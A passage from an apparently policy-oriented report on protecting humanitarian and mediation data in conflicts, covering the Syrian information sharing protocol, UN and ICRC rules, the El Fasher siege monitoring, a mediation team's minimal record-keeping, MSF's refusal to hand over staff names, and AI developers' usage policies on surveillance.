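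It then looks up how sensitive its data are in the *Syrian Arab Republic Information Sharing Protocol* (2025), which sorts data into four classes. The protocol dates from four months after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government.

| Sensitivity | Examples | Who may receive the data |
|---|---|---|
| Low or none | Number of attacks on health facilities in each community; places contaminated with explosives | Anyone |
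| Moderate | Numbers of schools and bakeries in each community, without coordinates | The wider humanitarian community, for a stated purpose |
| High | Areas of control; number of aid workers in each community | A small group of organisations that deliver aid |
| Severe | Lists of aid recipients; warehouse locations; coordinates of health facilities | One other organisation at a time, after a formal request |

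The charity's register belongs in the severe class. Before collecting any names, the charity should do a data impact assessment, which IASC recommends for all work with sensitive data. It lists the expected benefits and harms, involves the families if it can, and changes or drops the plan if the harms would still outweigh the benefits. It might find that its builders need the coordinates but not the note about women.

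A ministry may then ask for the list. Under the protocol, it should do so in writing, give a purpose, request only what that purpose requires and say when it will destroy the data. The charity should log the request and find out what the ministry needs. Totals are normally enough to check whether the aid is fair. To check that no family gets the same help twice, officials need names, but not other personal details or access to the charity's database. If the charity agrees to share, it should tell the families why and, if time allows, sign an agreement that limits how the ministry uses the data.

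The rule is stricter where control is changing or security is getting worse. Staff who manage information there must not share it with any authority unless all the relevant partners have freely agreed. A local data officer who is afraid to refuse an official's request can cite this rule, but it won't help much if the official is backed by soldiers.

If a laptop holding the register disappears, the charity follows its own incident procedure and reports the main facts to a registry shared across the response, so that others can learn from the loss. When the repairs are finished, the charity deletes the data it no longer needs.

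Deletion is harder when an operation closes quickly. The Data Responsibility Working Group's *Responsabilité des données dans la réduction rapide de la taille* (2025), a draft checklist for such closures, has organisations decide whether to keep, publish, transfer or destroy each dataset. Before destroying a register, the charity could make a table of totals that is safe to keep. It should also cancel departing staff's passwords and tell families what will happen to their details.

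Parts of the Syrian protocol are inconsistent, so even careful staff could easily classify the same file differently. A note above its table classes all household information as severely sensitive and "not to be shared", but the table puts some household survey results in the moderate class. Analysis of incidents that blocked aid workers' access appears under both high and severe.

### Sharing a list with an armed group

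An invented case in IASC's guidance shows how flexible the rules can be. An armed faction controls the north of a country and demands monthly lists of aid recipients and detailed household data. Its fighters also stop convoys and order staff to hand over their devices and passwords. After assessing the impact on recipients, the aid organisations decide to share the personal data to keep their access to the north and avoid endangering their staff. They agree to tell recipients about the sharing and to set up safeguards against misuse by the faction.

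The decision could be right, since people in the north badly need food and protection, but the safeguards are much weaker than they sound. The organisations can encrypt the list when they send it and leave out details the faction doesn't need, but they can't stop a commander from copying it afterwards. Telling recipients that the list will be shared helps only if they can then remove their names without losing their food, and IASC doesn't say in its example that they can.

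The organisations making the assessment also have a stake in the answer, because they could lose access and put their own colleagues at risk if they refuse. A reviewer who doesn't depend on the faction's permission could better judge whether the recipients' interests came first.

### What the UN added

The United Nations (2024) privacy policy for its Secretariat is binding on staff, including those in OCHA and the departments responsible for mediation and peacekeeping. It covers personal data and "non-personal data in a sensitive context", meaning data that identify nobody but could put individuals or groups at risk. This would include, for example, a map of minority villages.

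Each office must review all its uses of such data at least once every three years. It must also carry out a data impact assessment in certain cases, such as when it handles sensitive data, combines several datasets on a large scale or uses AI to process data. The assessment must consider not processing the data at all.

Other parts of the policy are looser. One passage allows the UN to transfer personal data only to recipients that protect them about as well as the UN does, but another requires the responsible official only to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure this. Officials must tell people about a breach "when appropriate", and the policy sets no deadline. Internal auditors may check compliance from time to time, but they don't have to.

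OCHA revised its guidelines in January 2025 to match this policy and the latest IASC guidance. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data, the guidelines set a minimum standard for OCHA and apply to data that other organisations handle in work OCHA coordinates, such as joint needs surveys. The revision explains how OCHA should comply with the Secretariat policy and what it should do in groups it helps run, such as those on cash aid. It also simplified the templates, which may help busy field offices more than adding another principle would.

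The UN System Chief Executives Board's *Principles on Personal Data Protection and Privacy* (2018) give all UN organisations a basic framework for handling personal data.

The Red Cross handbook on data protection covers the law in more detail than the IASC guidance but concentrates on personal data. In its chapter *Basic principles of data protection*, proportionality means that an organisation should use the least intrusive measure available when it limits people's data rights. Confidentiality can limit a person's right to see a file. For instance, a man may ask for his missing brother's tracing file, which names the neighbour who saw soldiers take the brother away. Giving him the whole file could endanger the neighbour. The handbook also has a chapter on AI.

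### Are mediators covered?

The IASC guidance is for organisations "engaged in humanitarian action", and its long list of intended readers doesn't mention mediators or peacebuilders. Someone who maps the parties to a land dispute may work in the same town as aid agencies without taking part in the humanitarian response. Conflict researchers who publish event data from another country are even further from the intended audience. Both could adopt the guidance, but it doesn't oblige them to.

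UN mediators, by contrast, have to follow the Secretariat's policy. It treats political opinions and affiliations as sensitive personal data, so a UN team that records a militia deputy's private support for a ceasefire must carry out a data impact assessment. The team would still have to do this after removing his name if the map could put him at risk.

The deputy may ask the UN whether it holds data about him, but officials can refuse if they owe someone else confidentiality. This exception is reasonable for mediation, because the map may also contain what his rivals said in private, but it means he may never be able to correct a mistake about himself.

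Private mediation groups depend on the law of the country where they are based. A group in Helsinki must follow European data protection law, whereas one based in the country at war may be covered only by that country's law, and its government may be one of the parties the group is trying to bring into negotiations.

### What the laws of war say

An army that uses a ration list to choose civilians to kill breaks the law, however it got the list. It is harder to determine whether the law allows the army to read the list at all.

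The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 has a rule for a similar problem. States in an international war must set up official bureaux that pass on news of detained and other protected civilians. A bureau must pass on information about a person unless this might harm that person or their relatives.

The ICRC (2025) argues for wider protection. It says a warring party that has agreed to humanitarian work and acts in good faith should respect the confidentiality of humanitarian data. It also says the party must not access confidential data that the laws of war explicitly protect, or that an organisation needs for tasks the treaties give it. This second, stricter rule seems to fit the Red Cross's tracing work well, but an ordinary charity's ration list may be covered only by the first, weaker one.

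The ICRC also holds that warring parties must actively protect aid operations. For example, an army that learns hackers are about to attack a relief agency must take feasible steps to protect the agency. This duty could help when the hackers are criminals, but an army is unlikely to warn an agency about attacks by the army's own intelligence service.

The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers have not settled whether civilian data have the same protection as civilian objects such as houses. If they do, deleting an aid register could be unlawful for the same reason as destroying a food warehouse. But a spy can copy a register without damaging it, so settling the question might do little to protect the people listed in it.

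In 2024, a Red Cross conference that includes states passed a resolution on protecting civilians from digital threats in war. Such resolutions don't create binding law by themselves. *Protection of civilians against digital threats* (de Kerviler) reproduces the resolution as a teaching case. The ICRC's *A steppingstone for more* (2025) discusses what should follow, including work on a digital emblem, which would mark protected computer systems much as a red cross marks an ambulance. Like humanitarian notification, the emblem could also help a dishonest attacker find targets.

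### Immunity and its limits

A 1946 convention protects UN premises from search and UN archives from seizure, and makes the UN immune from legal process unless it waives that immunity. A ministry therefore can't lawfully use the local courts to force a UN agency to hand over its register.

The ICRC negotiates similar protection country by country. Its headquarters agreement with Switzerland gives staff lasting immunity for what they say, write and do in their official work, and makes their papers inviolable. Luxembourg, where the ICRC has a cyber unit, agreed in 2022 to protect the ICRC's data centres from interference too. In a separate memorandum, the ICRC defends its refusal to disclose confidential communications in court cases and public inquiries, saying it needs confidentiality to reach people in conflicts and keep its staff safe.

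The ICRC's *Status update* gives a practical reason for immunity. Some countries make contact with armed groups illegal, but ICRC staff often have to talk to such groups to reach people under the groups' control. If staff had no immunity, a prosecutor could treat their phone logs as evidence of a crime.

Immunity protects data only from people who respect it, and it did not stop the Houthis from taking UN servers in Sanaa. The same immunity that stops a hostile ministry from getting a court order can also stop a refugee from suing the agency that lost her data.

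### European law and local organisations

Most charities have no such immunity. If a charity has its headquarters in Paris, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies even when its staff register families in Syria. The charity needs a legal basis for handling their data and extra justification for recording sensitive facts such as health or ethnicity. An order from a government outside the EU isn't by itself a valid reason to hand the data over.

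European data protection law covers only data about identifiable people. A table showing which villages are home to a minority could therefore fall outside it, although the UN Secretariat would have to assess the same table. European regulators also can't protect a charity's driver in Damascus if the police there arrest him because the charity's Paris office refused to hand over data.

A Syrian charity is in a much weaker position. The Syrian protocol acknowledges that organisations without immunities may have a legal duty to give the government certain data. The protocol can't override that duty, so it mostly advises these organisations to negotiate over how much to share. Their staff also live under the authority whose requests they might refuse, often with their families nearby.

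This weakens the protection of data that come from a stronger organisation. If a UN agency gives its local partner a list of 2,000 families for food deliveries, the UN's own copy is immune, but the police can order the partner to hand over its copy. A data-sharing agreement may require the partner to warn the agency, but the police may already have the list by then.

### Who can complain?

A person's chance of getting a mistake corrected or an injury recognised depends largely on who holds the data.

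| Holder | Where a person can complain | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| UN Secretariat, including OCHA | The responsible UN office, then an internal committee | Access, correction, deletion or limits on use |
| Other UN agencies, such as WFP | The agency | Whatever its own policy allows |
| Charity based in the EU | The charity, a national regulator or a court | Orders, fines or compensation |
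| Local charity outside the EU | The charity, then any regulator or court the country has | Depends on national law |

Under the UN Secretariat's policy, a person who wants data corrected or deleted must show that the request is well founded. The head of the office that holds the data normally decides. If the request is refused, the person can usually ask a committee to review the decision within 30 days. The committee makes a recommendation, and a senior UN official makes the final decision. UN staff may be able to challenge that decision through the organisation's internal justice system. Anyone else has to rely on separate rules or on a contract with the UN, which displaced people who receive food aid rarely have.

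The policy doesn't mention compensation, and its complaints procedure covers only personal data. If OCHA published a map that led a militia to a village, the villagers could not use the procedure to complain, even though the map would count as sensitive data under the policy.

After the breach in Gaza, Access Now called on WFP to publish an independent investigation and to ask the affected people what protection and redress they needed. Access Now also asked national authorities to investigate the attack. The authorities could pursue the hackers, but because WFP has immunity, they might need its consent to examine its systems or question its staff.

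### Are the rules followed?

According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data, aid organisations have adopted at least one of the IASC's recommended actions since 2021 in 21 countries with a humanitarian response plan, most often an information sharing protocol. In 2023 the Centre reported that organisations were using the guidance in at least 20 responses, including those in Afghanistan and Ukraine. The two figures measure slightly different things, so they don't show that adoption has stalled.

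The counts don't show whether anyone follows the rules either. A country is counted once it has a protocol, even if field staff don't follow it. IASC itself describes practice as "often inconsistent", for reasons including a lack of accountability, too few trained staff and large differences between headquarters and field offices.

Individual cases show serious gaps in compliance. UNHCR did not carry out the full data impact assessment that its policy required before it registered the Rohingya. Access Now has asked which assessments WFP carried out before it used its registration system in Gaza, and whether it published the results. These two cases don't show how often organisations break the rules, because failures attract attention, while an agency's decision not to collect data usually goes unnoticed.

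There are some signs of better practice. The Centre for Humanitarian Data has trained nearly 500 staff of local organisations in the Central African Republic, Lebanon, Myanmar, Somalia and Sudan since 2023, according to its *Building trust*. Organisations also show some restraint in what they publish. The Centre's *Changes to data availability on HDX in 2025* left Ethiopia, Palestine, Myanmar and Venezuela out of one measure because data on people's needs there either did not exist or were too sensitive to share.

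Training and missing datasets are weak evidence of compliance, though. Better evidence would be how many projects completed an impact assessment, how many changed as a result, and how often organisations refused a request for names. The sector's incident registries and yearly diagnostics could supply some of these figures without exposing anyone.

Funding cuts make compliance harder. *Aid cuts erode humanitarian data as U.N. seeks $8B* (Heilprin, 2026) reports that monitoring systems, needs assessments and institutional records are at risk. Smaller programmes may collect less data, which lowers the risk to new recipients, but existing registers remain after the funding ends. If a charity dismisses its only data officer within a week, a list of 50,000 people may stay in an online account that nobody monitors.

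### Does it matter that the guidance is voluntary?

The IASC says its principles are not a compliance standard. Under the Syrian protocol, for example, if one organisation breaks the rules, the others try to settle the matter with it directly. If this fails, the chair of the coordinating group calls a meeting. The protocol does not provide for fines or expulsion.

IASC replies that its guidance is meant to add to binding rules, not replace them. Each organisation remains responsible for its own data under its own policies and any applicable law. A UN agency with immunity and a local charity that must obey the government have very different legal duties, so common guidance has to leave room for both. The guidance can also cover information that many privacy laws leave out, such as the location of a clinic.

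This is a good argument against expecting IASC to regulate. It is a weaker reason for having so little outside checking, since an organisation could accept an independent audit without giving up its immunity. Access Now wants donors to ask the agencies they fund in Gaza for independent audits, and to pay for them. Donors have the leverage to do this, but many are governments that might want to see the data themselves, so the auditors should report on how an agency protects its lists without passing on the lists.

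### The rules and the six routes to misuse

| Route | What the rules offer | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Security duties, incident procedures and deletion | Recover a copied file |
| Seizure | Immunity for UN and ICRC premises and records | Restrain soldiers who ignore immunity |
| Official demand | Immunity for some holders; tests for judging a request | Free a local charity from its own country's law |
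| Agreed sharing | Impact assessments and sharing agreements | Control a recipient that breaks its promise or loses power |
| Open publication | Sensitivity classes and checks on non-personal data | Recall a downloaded map, or bind researchers outside the sector |
| Reuse by the holder or its funder | Limits on purpose; assessments of risky new uses | Guarantee an outside check on a UN body |

The rules can have the most effect on publication and reuse, because the organisation makes those decisions itself. For example, a field office that follows the Syrian protocol won't put a hospital's coordinates online. Even these protections depend on staff who know the local conflict and have time to consider the risks.

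Data that an agency agrees to share is harder to control. A contract can forbid a ministry to pass names on, but if the ministry breaks the contract, the agency can't get the names back, just as UNHCR couldn't recall the Rohingya lists from Myanmar.

The rules are weakest against seizure and official demands, especially when a local organisation holds the data. Immunity and careful procedures may delay officials or persuade them to accept totals instead of names. If officials are able and willing to arrest staff, names are reliably safe only when nobody in the office can retrieve them.

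## When should an organisation decline to collect or publish data, and how should it protect the rest?

If soldiers can get a list by arresting the people who keep it, the surest way to stop them is not to make the list. But people also die because nobody warned them or because aid agencies didn't know where they were, so an organisation has to weigh the harm its data could do against the harm of working without the data.

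### What publication achieved in El Fasher

The siege of El Fasher in Darfur is a good test of openness because researchers predicted the outcome early and warned about it in public. Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab followed the city through satellite images and reports from the ground. Its director told a committee of British MPs what the lab had predicted and when (Raymond, 2026, *Written Testimony*).

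In July 2023 the lab concluded that the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) would probably attack as many as 1.5 million people in and around the city. That month Raymond told members of the UN Security Council that they had about four months to send peacekeepers, because the RSF's pickup trucks could use the roads again once the dry season began. He suggested moving a brigade from South Sudan but admitted that the Council was unlikely to do it.

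The US State Department was paying for the lab's work at the time. In January 2024 the lab turned down further American money so that it could issue warnings independently, and private donors funded it instead. That April it reported arson attacks on nine villages west of the city and declared that the siege had begun. It published nearly 70 reports during the siege, about one every nine days.

The RSF captured El Fasher on 26 October 2025. Within three days the lab had found evidence of mass killing. Its images showed objects between 1.3 and 2 metres long, about the length of a body on the ground, many with reddish patches around them. Raymond said in Democracy Now!'s *Mass Killings Reported in Sudan as RSF Seizes El Fasher* (2025) that a day later the objects beside the earthen wall around the city had not moved and there were more of them.

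An object of that size could be something else, so the lab compared the images with videos and testimony. ABC News' *Blood visible from space in Sudan shows evidence of Darfur genocide* (2025) describes what the lab saw at a former children's hospital where the RSF held prisoners. One day people were standing in a line, and the next day there was a pile in the corner that matched them in colour and length. Women who had escaped to the town of Tawila said they heard gunshots after fighters separated out the men.

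Others could check these findings because the images came from commercial satellites. The Associated Press obtained the same images and saw the details the lab had described at two suspected mass graves (Newsday, 2025). Photographs from a second company showed disturbed soil at both sites. The RSF denied killing anyone at the city's Saudi hospital, where about 460 people had reportedly died.

The images are much better evidence that a massacre took place than of how many people died. The lab said nobody could work out the number of bodies from the size of a grave. According to Raymond, the UN's human rights office counted at least 6,000 deaths in the first six days, while his lab thinks as many as 60,000 people may have been killed in October and November. The higher figure also relies on reports from local sources and journalists.

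A year later the city was still largely deserted. Radio Dabanga's *Yale report reveals El Fasher’s devastation a year after RSF takeover* (2026) describes how the lab measured plant growth, which people, animals and vehicles normally keep down. In early 2026 plant growth was 9% above the pre-war average across the city, but less than 3% above it in the neighbourhood where most of the remaining residents lived. Good rain alone would not easily explain the difference.

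Raymond called El Fasher "arguably the most accurately predicted" mass atrocity in history. He has an interest in saying so, but the published warnings are dated and anyone can check them. His lab also briefed British officials privately more than two dozen times. Better data would probably not have saved the city, because governments already had enough information to act and did not stop the attack.

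The reports may have done more for accountability. In July 2026 the International Criminal Court announced new evidence linking the attacks to top leaders, according to The Irish Times' *New evidence links Sudan attacks to top leadership, ICC says* (2026). In October the UN renewed its fact-finding mission after lobbying that the British government describes in UK Parliament's *Sudan* (2026). Yale's work isn't credited in either account, so its influence is uncertain.

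The RSF probably learned little from the reports that it could use against civilians. Its own fighters had surrounded the city and knew where they had killed people. They may have learned that bodies were visible from space, and they spent months burning and burying them, but killers have often hidden bodies for other reasons. The lab also did not need a register of residents to produce the reports. Publication is easiest to justify when the data expose what an armed group is doing without helping it find anyone.

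### A famine forecast that anyone may use

Pedersen (2026), in *CERES*, argues for openness even where misuse is possible. The CERES system estimates each week how likely 43 countries are to reach three levels of food crisis within 90 days. It combines rainfall, vegetation, food prices, household surveys, official hunger assessments and ACLED's conflict data. A sample record for Sudan from March 2026 gives a 72% chance of an emergency or worse and an 18% chance of famine.

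Pedersen publishes the forecasts under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, including people with no humanitarian purpose. Pedersen acknowledges this risk and accepts it in return for wide access and independent scrutiny. Scrutiny matters because nobody has yet shown that the system can forecast anything. Pedersen chose its weights by judgement and tried them on four severe crises whose outcomes were already known. Each new forecast goes into a permanent public record before the outcome is known, so outsiders can check whether the system works.

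The decision seems right for figures that cover whole countries. An army besieging a town knows far more about hunger there than it could learn from a national percentage. Grain traders who might hold back stock in the hope of higher prices already watch prices and rainfall.

Publishing more detailed forecasts would require a new decision. CERES already calculates provincial figures internally, and an army blocking food could use them to see where its blockade was working. Pedersen could not take back copies that people had already downloaded. The people who would suffer from misuse had no say in accepting the risk, whereas Pedersen's company sells subscriptions and gains from the attention.

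### The case for collecting less

Mac Ginty and Firchow (2024), in *The data myth*, challenge the belief that more data, faster data and impartial data lead to better peacebuilding. They think the belief persists partly because donors want figures they can audit and organisations compete for grants by showing that they have data. Holding data on a subject also gives an organisation authority over it, which is a reason to collect more.

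They are particularly doubtful about speed. Donors often fund projects for a year or less, but rebuilding trust may take a generation. Organisations also already collect data faster than they can analyse them. Numbers can also make a political dispute look like a technical fault. For example, a count of training sessions does not show whether the government has excluded half the district from power.

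Their argument is conceptual. They don't compare projects that collected a lot of data with projects that collected little, so they haven't shown that less data would bring more peace. They don't want organisations to stop collecting data, and they accept that timely data have obvious benefits in fast-moving emergencies. But if a dataset has no clear use, it has no benefit to justify even a small risk that it will hurt someone.

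Their recommendation that organisations get more out of the data they collect by reusing them is harder to apply to sensitive data. They describe a project in Sri Lanka that found several new uses for communities' own measures of peace. Reuse makes sense for data that are safe to publish, but reusing a map of who privately supports a ceasefire would let more people see it, and any of them could leak it.

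Not creating a list also protects the staff who would have kept it. If an official demands names that an organisation holds, someone has to refuse, lie or hand them over. If there is no list, staff can truthfully say so, although the official may not believe them.

Declining to collect data also harms people, and this harm is harder to notice because a family that no agency has registered may go hungry without appearing in any report. A mediator who can work from memory therefore has a strong case for keeping no list. The case is weak for a clinic that has to know which patients need insulin, although the clinic could keep less data by letting patients carry their own treatment cards.

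### Five questions before collecting anything

Mac Ginty and Firchow propose questions on fifteen themes, including accuracy, cost, privacy and unintended consequences. A small team is unlikely to go through all fifteen each time. For an organisation that uses an AI model or analytics platform in its own work (a deployer), five questions cover most of the danger.

1. *Which decision will the data inform?* Someone should be able to name the decision, who will make it and when. If nobody can, the organisation should not collect the data.
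2. *What is the least detail that decision needs?* Staff should ask this about every column, and drop any column that could not change the decision.
3. *Who else might want the data?* The answer should include friendly governments, donors and people named in the file, as well as armed groups.
4. *What do they already know?* A public official's job title adds little to anyone's knowledge. What the official said in private could add a great deal.
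5. *What happens if control of the territory changes?* Staff should reread the file as if the most hostile person on their list had just taken over the office. If it would put someone in danger and they could not be sure of destroying it in time, they should not write it down.

The answers will often differ between columns of the same file. They may also conflict, because the detail a decision needs most can be the most dangerous one. The organisation should then look for another way to make the decision, such as asking people again when it has to be made. If there is no other way and lives depend on the data, the organisation should collect the data and spend more on protecting them.

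An organisation should ask the questions again before publishing, because outside readers will use the data to make different decisions. A water engineer needs to know how many people live in a camp, but not which family lives in which tent.

### A mediation team with 60 names

Suppose four people run a mediation group in a district where farmers and herders are fighting over a river crossing. The government holds the main town and a militia holds the hills. The group is considering 60 local leaders and wants to bring 12 of them to a first meeting in two months.

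The team must decide whom to invite and who could persuade them to come, and it doesn't need a network file for this. Sixty people form 1,770 pairs, too many to investigate in two months. Four people who know the district can choose 12 names in an afternoon. They may favour people they already like, so they should ask a trusted colleague from outside the district to challenge their choices. They don't need scores for influence or attitude either, since they can discuss both without writing anything down.

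Of the 60 leaders, 47 hold public positions, such as village chief, councillor or militia commander. The other 13, such as a trader who lends money to both sides, have influence that few people know about. Six of the 47 have also told the team something in confidence, including a militia deputy who would accept a ceasefire.

Because the government and the militia both know who the 47 are, the team can list their names, positions and areas, and whether it has invited them. The six who confided in the team should appear in the list just like the others. If the team left out the deputy but included every other senior figure in the militia, his absence could expose him.

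| Information | Storage | Who sees it | When the team destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, positions and areas of 47 public figures, and whether the team invited them | Encrypted file | All four staff | One month after the meeting |
| Names and phone numbers of the 13 others | One sheet of paper, away from the office | Two mediators | One week after the meeting |
| What people said in private | Memory | The two mediators who heard it | Nothing to destroy |
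| Totals and results | Report to the donor | The donor, and possibly anyone | No need |

Paper protects the 13 from a hacker abroad, but a soldier who finds the sheet can read it at once. A mediator who relies on memory instead may leave, misremember or come under pressure in detention. Having two people hear each confidence guards against the first two problems but gives an interrogator a second person to question. The mediators should check with the deputy again before relying on what he said, because he may have changed his mind.

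Because of the fifth question, the team does not record in the file which leaders attend the government's security meetings, although those meetings would be an easy place to invite them. The record would be harmless while the government holds the town, but if the militia captured the town, it would look like a list of collaborators. The team also agrees in advance to destroy the file and the sheet, without waiting for instructions, if fighting reaches the next town.

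A language model could help summarise news reports about the dispute. The team should not paste interview notes into an online AI service, because that would create a copy outside its control. Even a model on the team's own laptop would need written notes to work from.

The team gives the donor a summary without names, reporting that it considered 60 leaders, that 12 came to the meeting, and that they agreed to open the crossing two days a week. The donor has a fair reason to check that the meeting took place. An auditor could do this without copying the names, by looking at receipts for the hall and food or speaking to participants who agree to it.

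If the talks continue for years, the team will sometimes need information it has destroyed. Rebuilding the list might take several days of phone calls, but the new list would at least be up to date.

### What each protection can stop

No source has measured how these protections compare, so the ratings below are judgements of how well each one can guard against the six routes by which data reach the wrong people or are used for the wrong purpose.

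| Protection | Theft | Seizure | Official demand | Agreed sharing | Open publication | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal collection | High | High | High | High | High | High |
| Separate storage of names | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Encryption | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | None | None |
| Coarser or delayed publication | None | None | None | None | High | None |
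| Tiered access | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Deletion drills | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | None | Medium |
| Refusing requests | None | None | Medium | High | None | Medium |

Minimal collection works against every route to misuse because data that was never collected cannot be stolen, handed over on demand or reused. The data an organisation does collect still needs other defences.

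Separate storage means keeping names in one place and the rest of each record in another, linked by a code, so that a thief has to find both. But a ministry can order the organisation to hand over both, and a detailed record may identify someone even without their name.

Encryption is very useful when someone steals a laptop that is switched off, but it fails against intruders who pose as legitimate users, as in the Red Cross attack, and against soldiers who can force an employee to enter the password.

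Tiered access limits that danger by letting each person open only the data they need. A driver might see today's addresses, while only a manager abroad could open the full register. Officials could still threaten the driver to put pressure on the manager.

Publishing data later or in less detail protects people from readers of the public version, but not from a hacker who steals the exact version from the organisation's server.

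In a deletion drill, staff practise finding and destroying every copy of a file. The first attempt will probably turn up copies that nobody remembered, in email attachments, phone backups and messaging groups. Those copies matter because the risk builds up over time. If each copy has a chance $p$ of leaking in a year, and the copies leak independently, the chance that at least one of $n$ copies leaks within $t$ years is

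$$1-(1-p)^{nt}$$

If each copy of a dataset independently had a 5% chance of leaking each year (an invented figure), a single copy that staff destroy after six months would have a 2.5% chance of leaking. If five copies stayed in use for four years, the chance of at least one leaking would be 64%.

Organisations should delete records on a fixed timetable. In many countries it is a crime to destroy records after an official has lawfully demanded them, so staff who wait for a threat may no longer be able to delete them legally. Organisations should also avoid destroying evidence of abuses. Before deleting a record that could help convict someone, they could send a copy to an investigator outside the country, provided the witnesses agree.

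### What refusing can cost

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) had to keep a list of its employees, so when Israel demanded the list, MSF could only hand it over or refuse. According to MSF (2026), it briefly offered to share some names but withdrew the offer after failing to get assurances, including that Israel would use the names only for administration.

Israel then banned MSF from Gaza and the West Bank, as Middle East Eye's *Israel bans MSF from Gaza* (2026) reports. MSF says it provided 800,000 consultations in 2025, supported one in five hospital beds and assisted at one in three births. Aid groups got little quick help from the courts, and Israel's High Court later urged them to drop their challenges to the registration system, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court urges international aid groups to withdraw registration petitions*.

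MSF's refusal kept the list from Israel, but patients bore much of the harm. The choice was still defensible, because MSF had lost 15 colleagues since October 2023 and could not have taken the names back once it had shared them. An organisation in this position should decide before a demand arrives which data it would never hand over, and plan who could treat its patients if it had to leave.

Donors also ask for data, but their requests can be easier to resist because totals are often enough. The Yale lab gave up American funding to speak freely, but it found other donors, which few local groups could count on doing.

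### Can a small group afford this?

Some of the best protections take little money or staff time. Leaving a column out costs nothing, and most phones and laptops come with encryption. At ten minutes per leader, the mediation team could decide what to record about its 60 leaders in ten hours. Two half-day deletion drills a year would take another four working days across the whole team.

Other protections are harder for a team of four. Tiered access achieves little if everyone does every job, and a group with one office may have nowhere safe to store names separately from the other records. A larger partner abroad could hold the second half of the file, but its own government might then demand the data.

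Refusing a request for data may cost an organisation more than any other protection. If one donor provides half of a group's budget and wants the names of everyone at a meeting, refusing could force the group to close. The donor is much better placed to prevent this. It could state in the grant agreement that it will never ask for participants' names, accept attendance totals as proof that the work was done, and pay for staff time spent protecting data.

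### Does consent mean much when aid depends on it?

A hungry parent who is asked for fingerprints in return for food has little choice but to agree. An agency can make consent more meaningful by asking only about uses that the food doesn't depend on. For example, it could issue the ration card first and then ask whether it may share the family's details with a ministry, making clear that refusing won't affect the ration. For data that the agency needs to deliver food, it would be more honest to explain that the data is required than to ask for a signature.

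Employees can also feel pressure to agree to share their data. MSF consulted its Palestinian staff and promised not to share anyone's name without their agreement, but a nurse who refused might have feared that the hospital would lose its support. The New Arab's *MSF triggers backlash after saying it is 'prepared' to share list* (2026) reports that MSF's offer to share names angered activists and other aid workers in Gaza.

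Consent has limits even when nobody is under pressure. One villager can't agree on behalf of everyone else to publish a map showing that the village's residents belong to a minority. People also can't judge a risk that depends on who will govern the district in five years. An organisation should respect every refusal, but it should not treat consent as proof that sharing is safe.

The mediation team can't sensibly ask all 60 leaders for permission to map them, because it has never met some of them and asking would reveal to each side that a map exists. The team can tell the people it interviews what it plans to write down, and leave out anything they ask it to.

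## What should AI developers require of customers and build into their products?

The AI developer, meaning the company that builds or supplies the model or analytics platform, has a say over what all its customers do with the software, while an aid agency can decide what data it collects but not what other customers do. Deciding what to allow is difficult for the developer because a mediator and a security service may ask for the same thing, such as a ranking of the most influential people in a district.

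### Three requests about one district

Suppose a language model receives three requests about a district where farmers and herders are fighting.

| Request | People named | Who the user claims to be |
|---|---|---|
| Explain which kinds of leader usually matter in such disputes | None | A student |
| Rank the people in these interview notes by influence and show who links the two sides | 60 | A mediator |
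| Work out which of these people organised last week's protest and where they sleep | 60 | A mediator |

The model can answer the student's question no matter who is asking, because the answer exposes nobody and would be in a textbook on mediation. The request about where protesters sleep is also easy to judge. A mediator has no use for that information, so the model can refuse without knowing anything else about the user.

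The ranking is much harder. The model can look for clues in the material; transcripts of intercepted calls, for example, probably didn't come from a mediator. But a police officer who has seized a mediator's laptop could paste in the mediator's notes, and anyone can claim to work for a peace group. Replacing the names with codes doesn't settle the matter either, because the officer could do the same and keep the list linking codes to names.

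To judge the ranking request, the developer needs to know who the customer is, who will see the answer and whether any of them can order an arrest, none of which it can verify from a prompt.

### What the companies' policies forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all restrict surveillance. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed ban. Its current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require approval for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence use. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers tracking in one line. Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services (April 2025 version) has separate rules on tracking, profiling and facial recognition.

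| Company | Tracking and surveillance | Choosing targets | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No tracking of people or their "associations" without consent, even in data already collected | No weapons targeting or battlefield management | Contracts with some governments can change the limits |
| OpenAI | No monitoring or profiling of people through their private information without authorisation | Possible with approval | Case-by-case approval of a partner and use |
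| Google | No content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" | No specific rule, but a ban on inciting violence | Cases where large public benefits outweigh the harm |
| Microsoft | No unlawful tracking, and no persistent tracking without consent | No specific rule, but human oversight of decisions that could injure someone | Governments under independent courts may infer sensitive information about people |

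Anthropic's wording comes closest to describing the misuse of a stakeholder map, because it covers people's associations and data already collected. Read literally, it might also apply to mediators, who record the ties of people who haven't consented. The policy allows journalism and aggregated or anonymised analysis but doesn't mention peacebuilding, so a mediation team would be wise to ask Anthropic before using the model to map stakeholders.

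The exceptions matter because they apply to the customers with the most power to hurt people. OpenAI's separate principles for national security work rule out mass domestic surveillance, which OpenAI defines as a government's mass surveillance of its own population or others within its jurisdiction. This definition would cover a ministry spying on its own citizens, but not an army watching a population abroad. Targeting is "not categorically disallowed", though people must exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and OpenAI says it won't support war crimes.

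Aid agencies have obligations too. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a model's recommendation before anyone uses it to decide who is eligible for government benefits, assistance or essential services, unless the decision wholly favours the person affected. The agency also has to tell those affected that AI was involved. Both requirements would probably apply if a charity used Claude, Anthropic's model, to decide which families to drop from a ration list.

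### Checking customers and writing contracts

A developer can check a customer before allowing it to analyse named people in a conflict, for example by asking who funds the customer, where the data came from and who will receive the results. This would stop a security service that applies under its own name, and it would make a front organisation harder to run. The check would still miss someone who steals a charity's password, or an approved customer that becomes dangerous after a coup.

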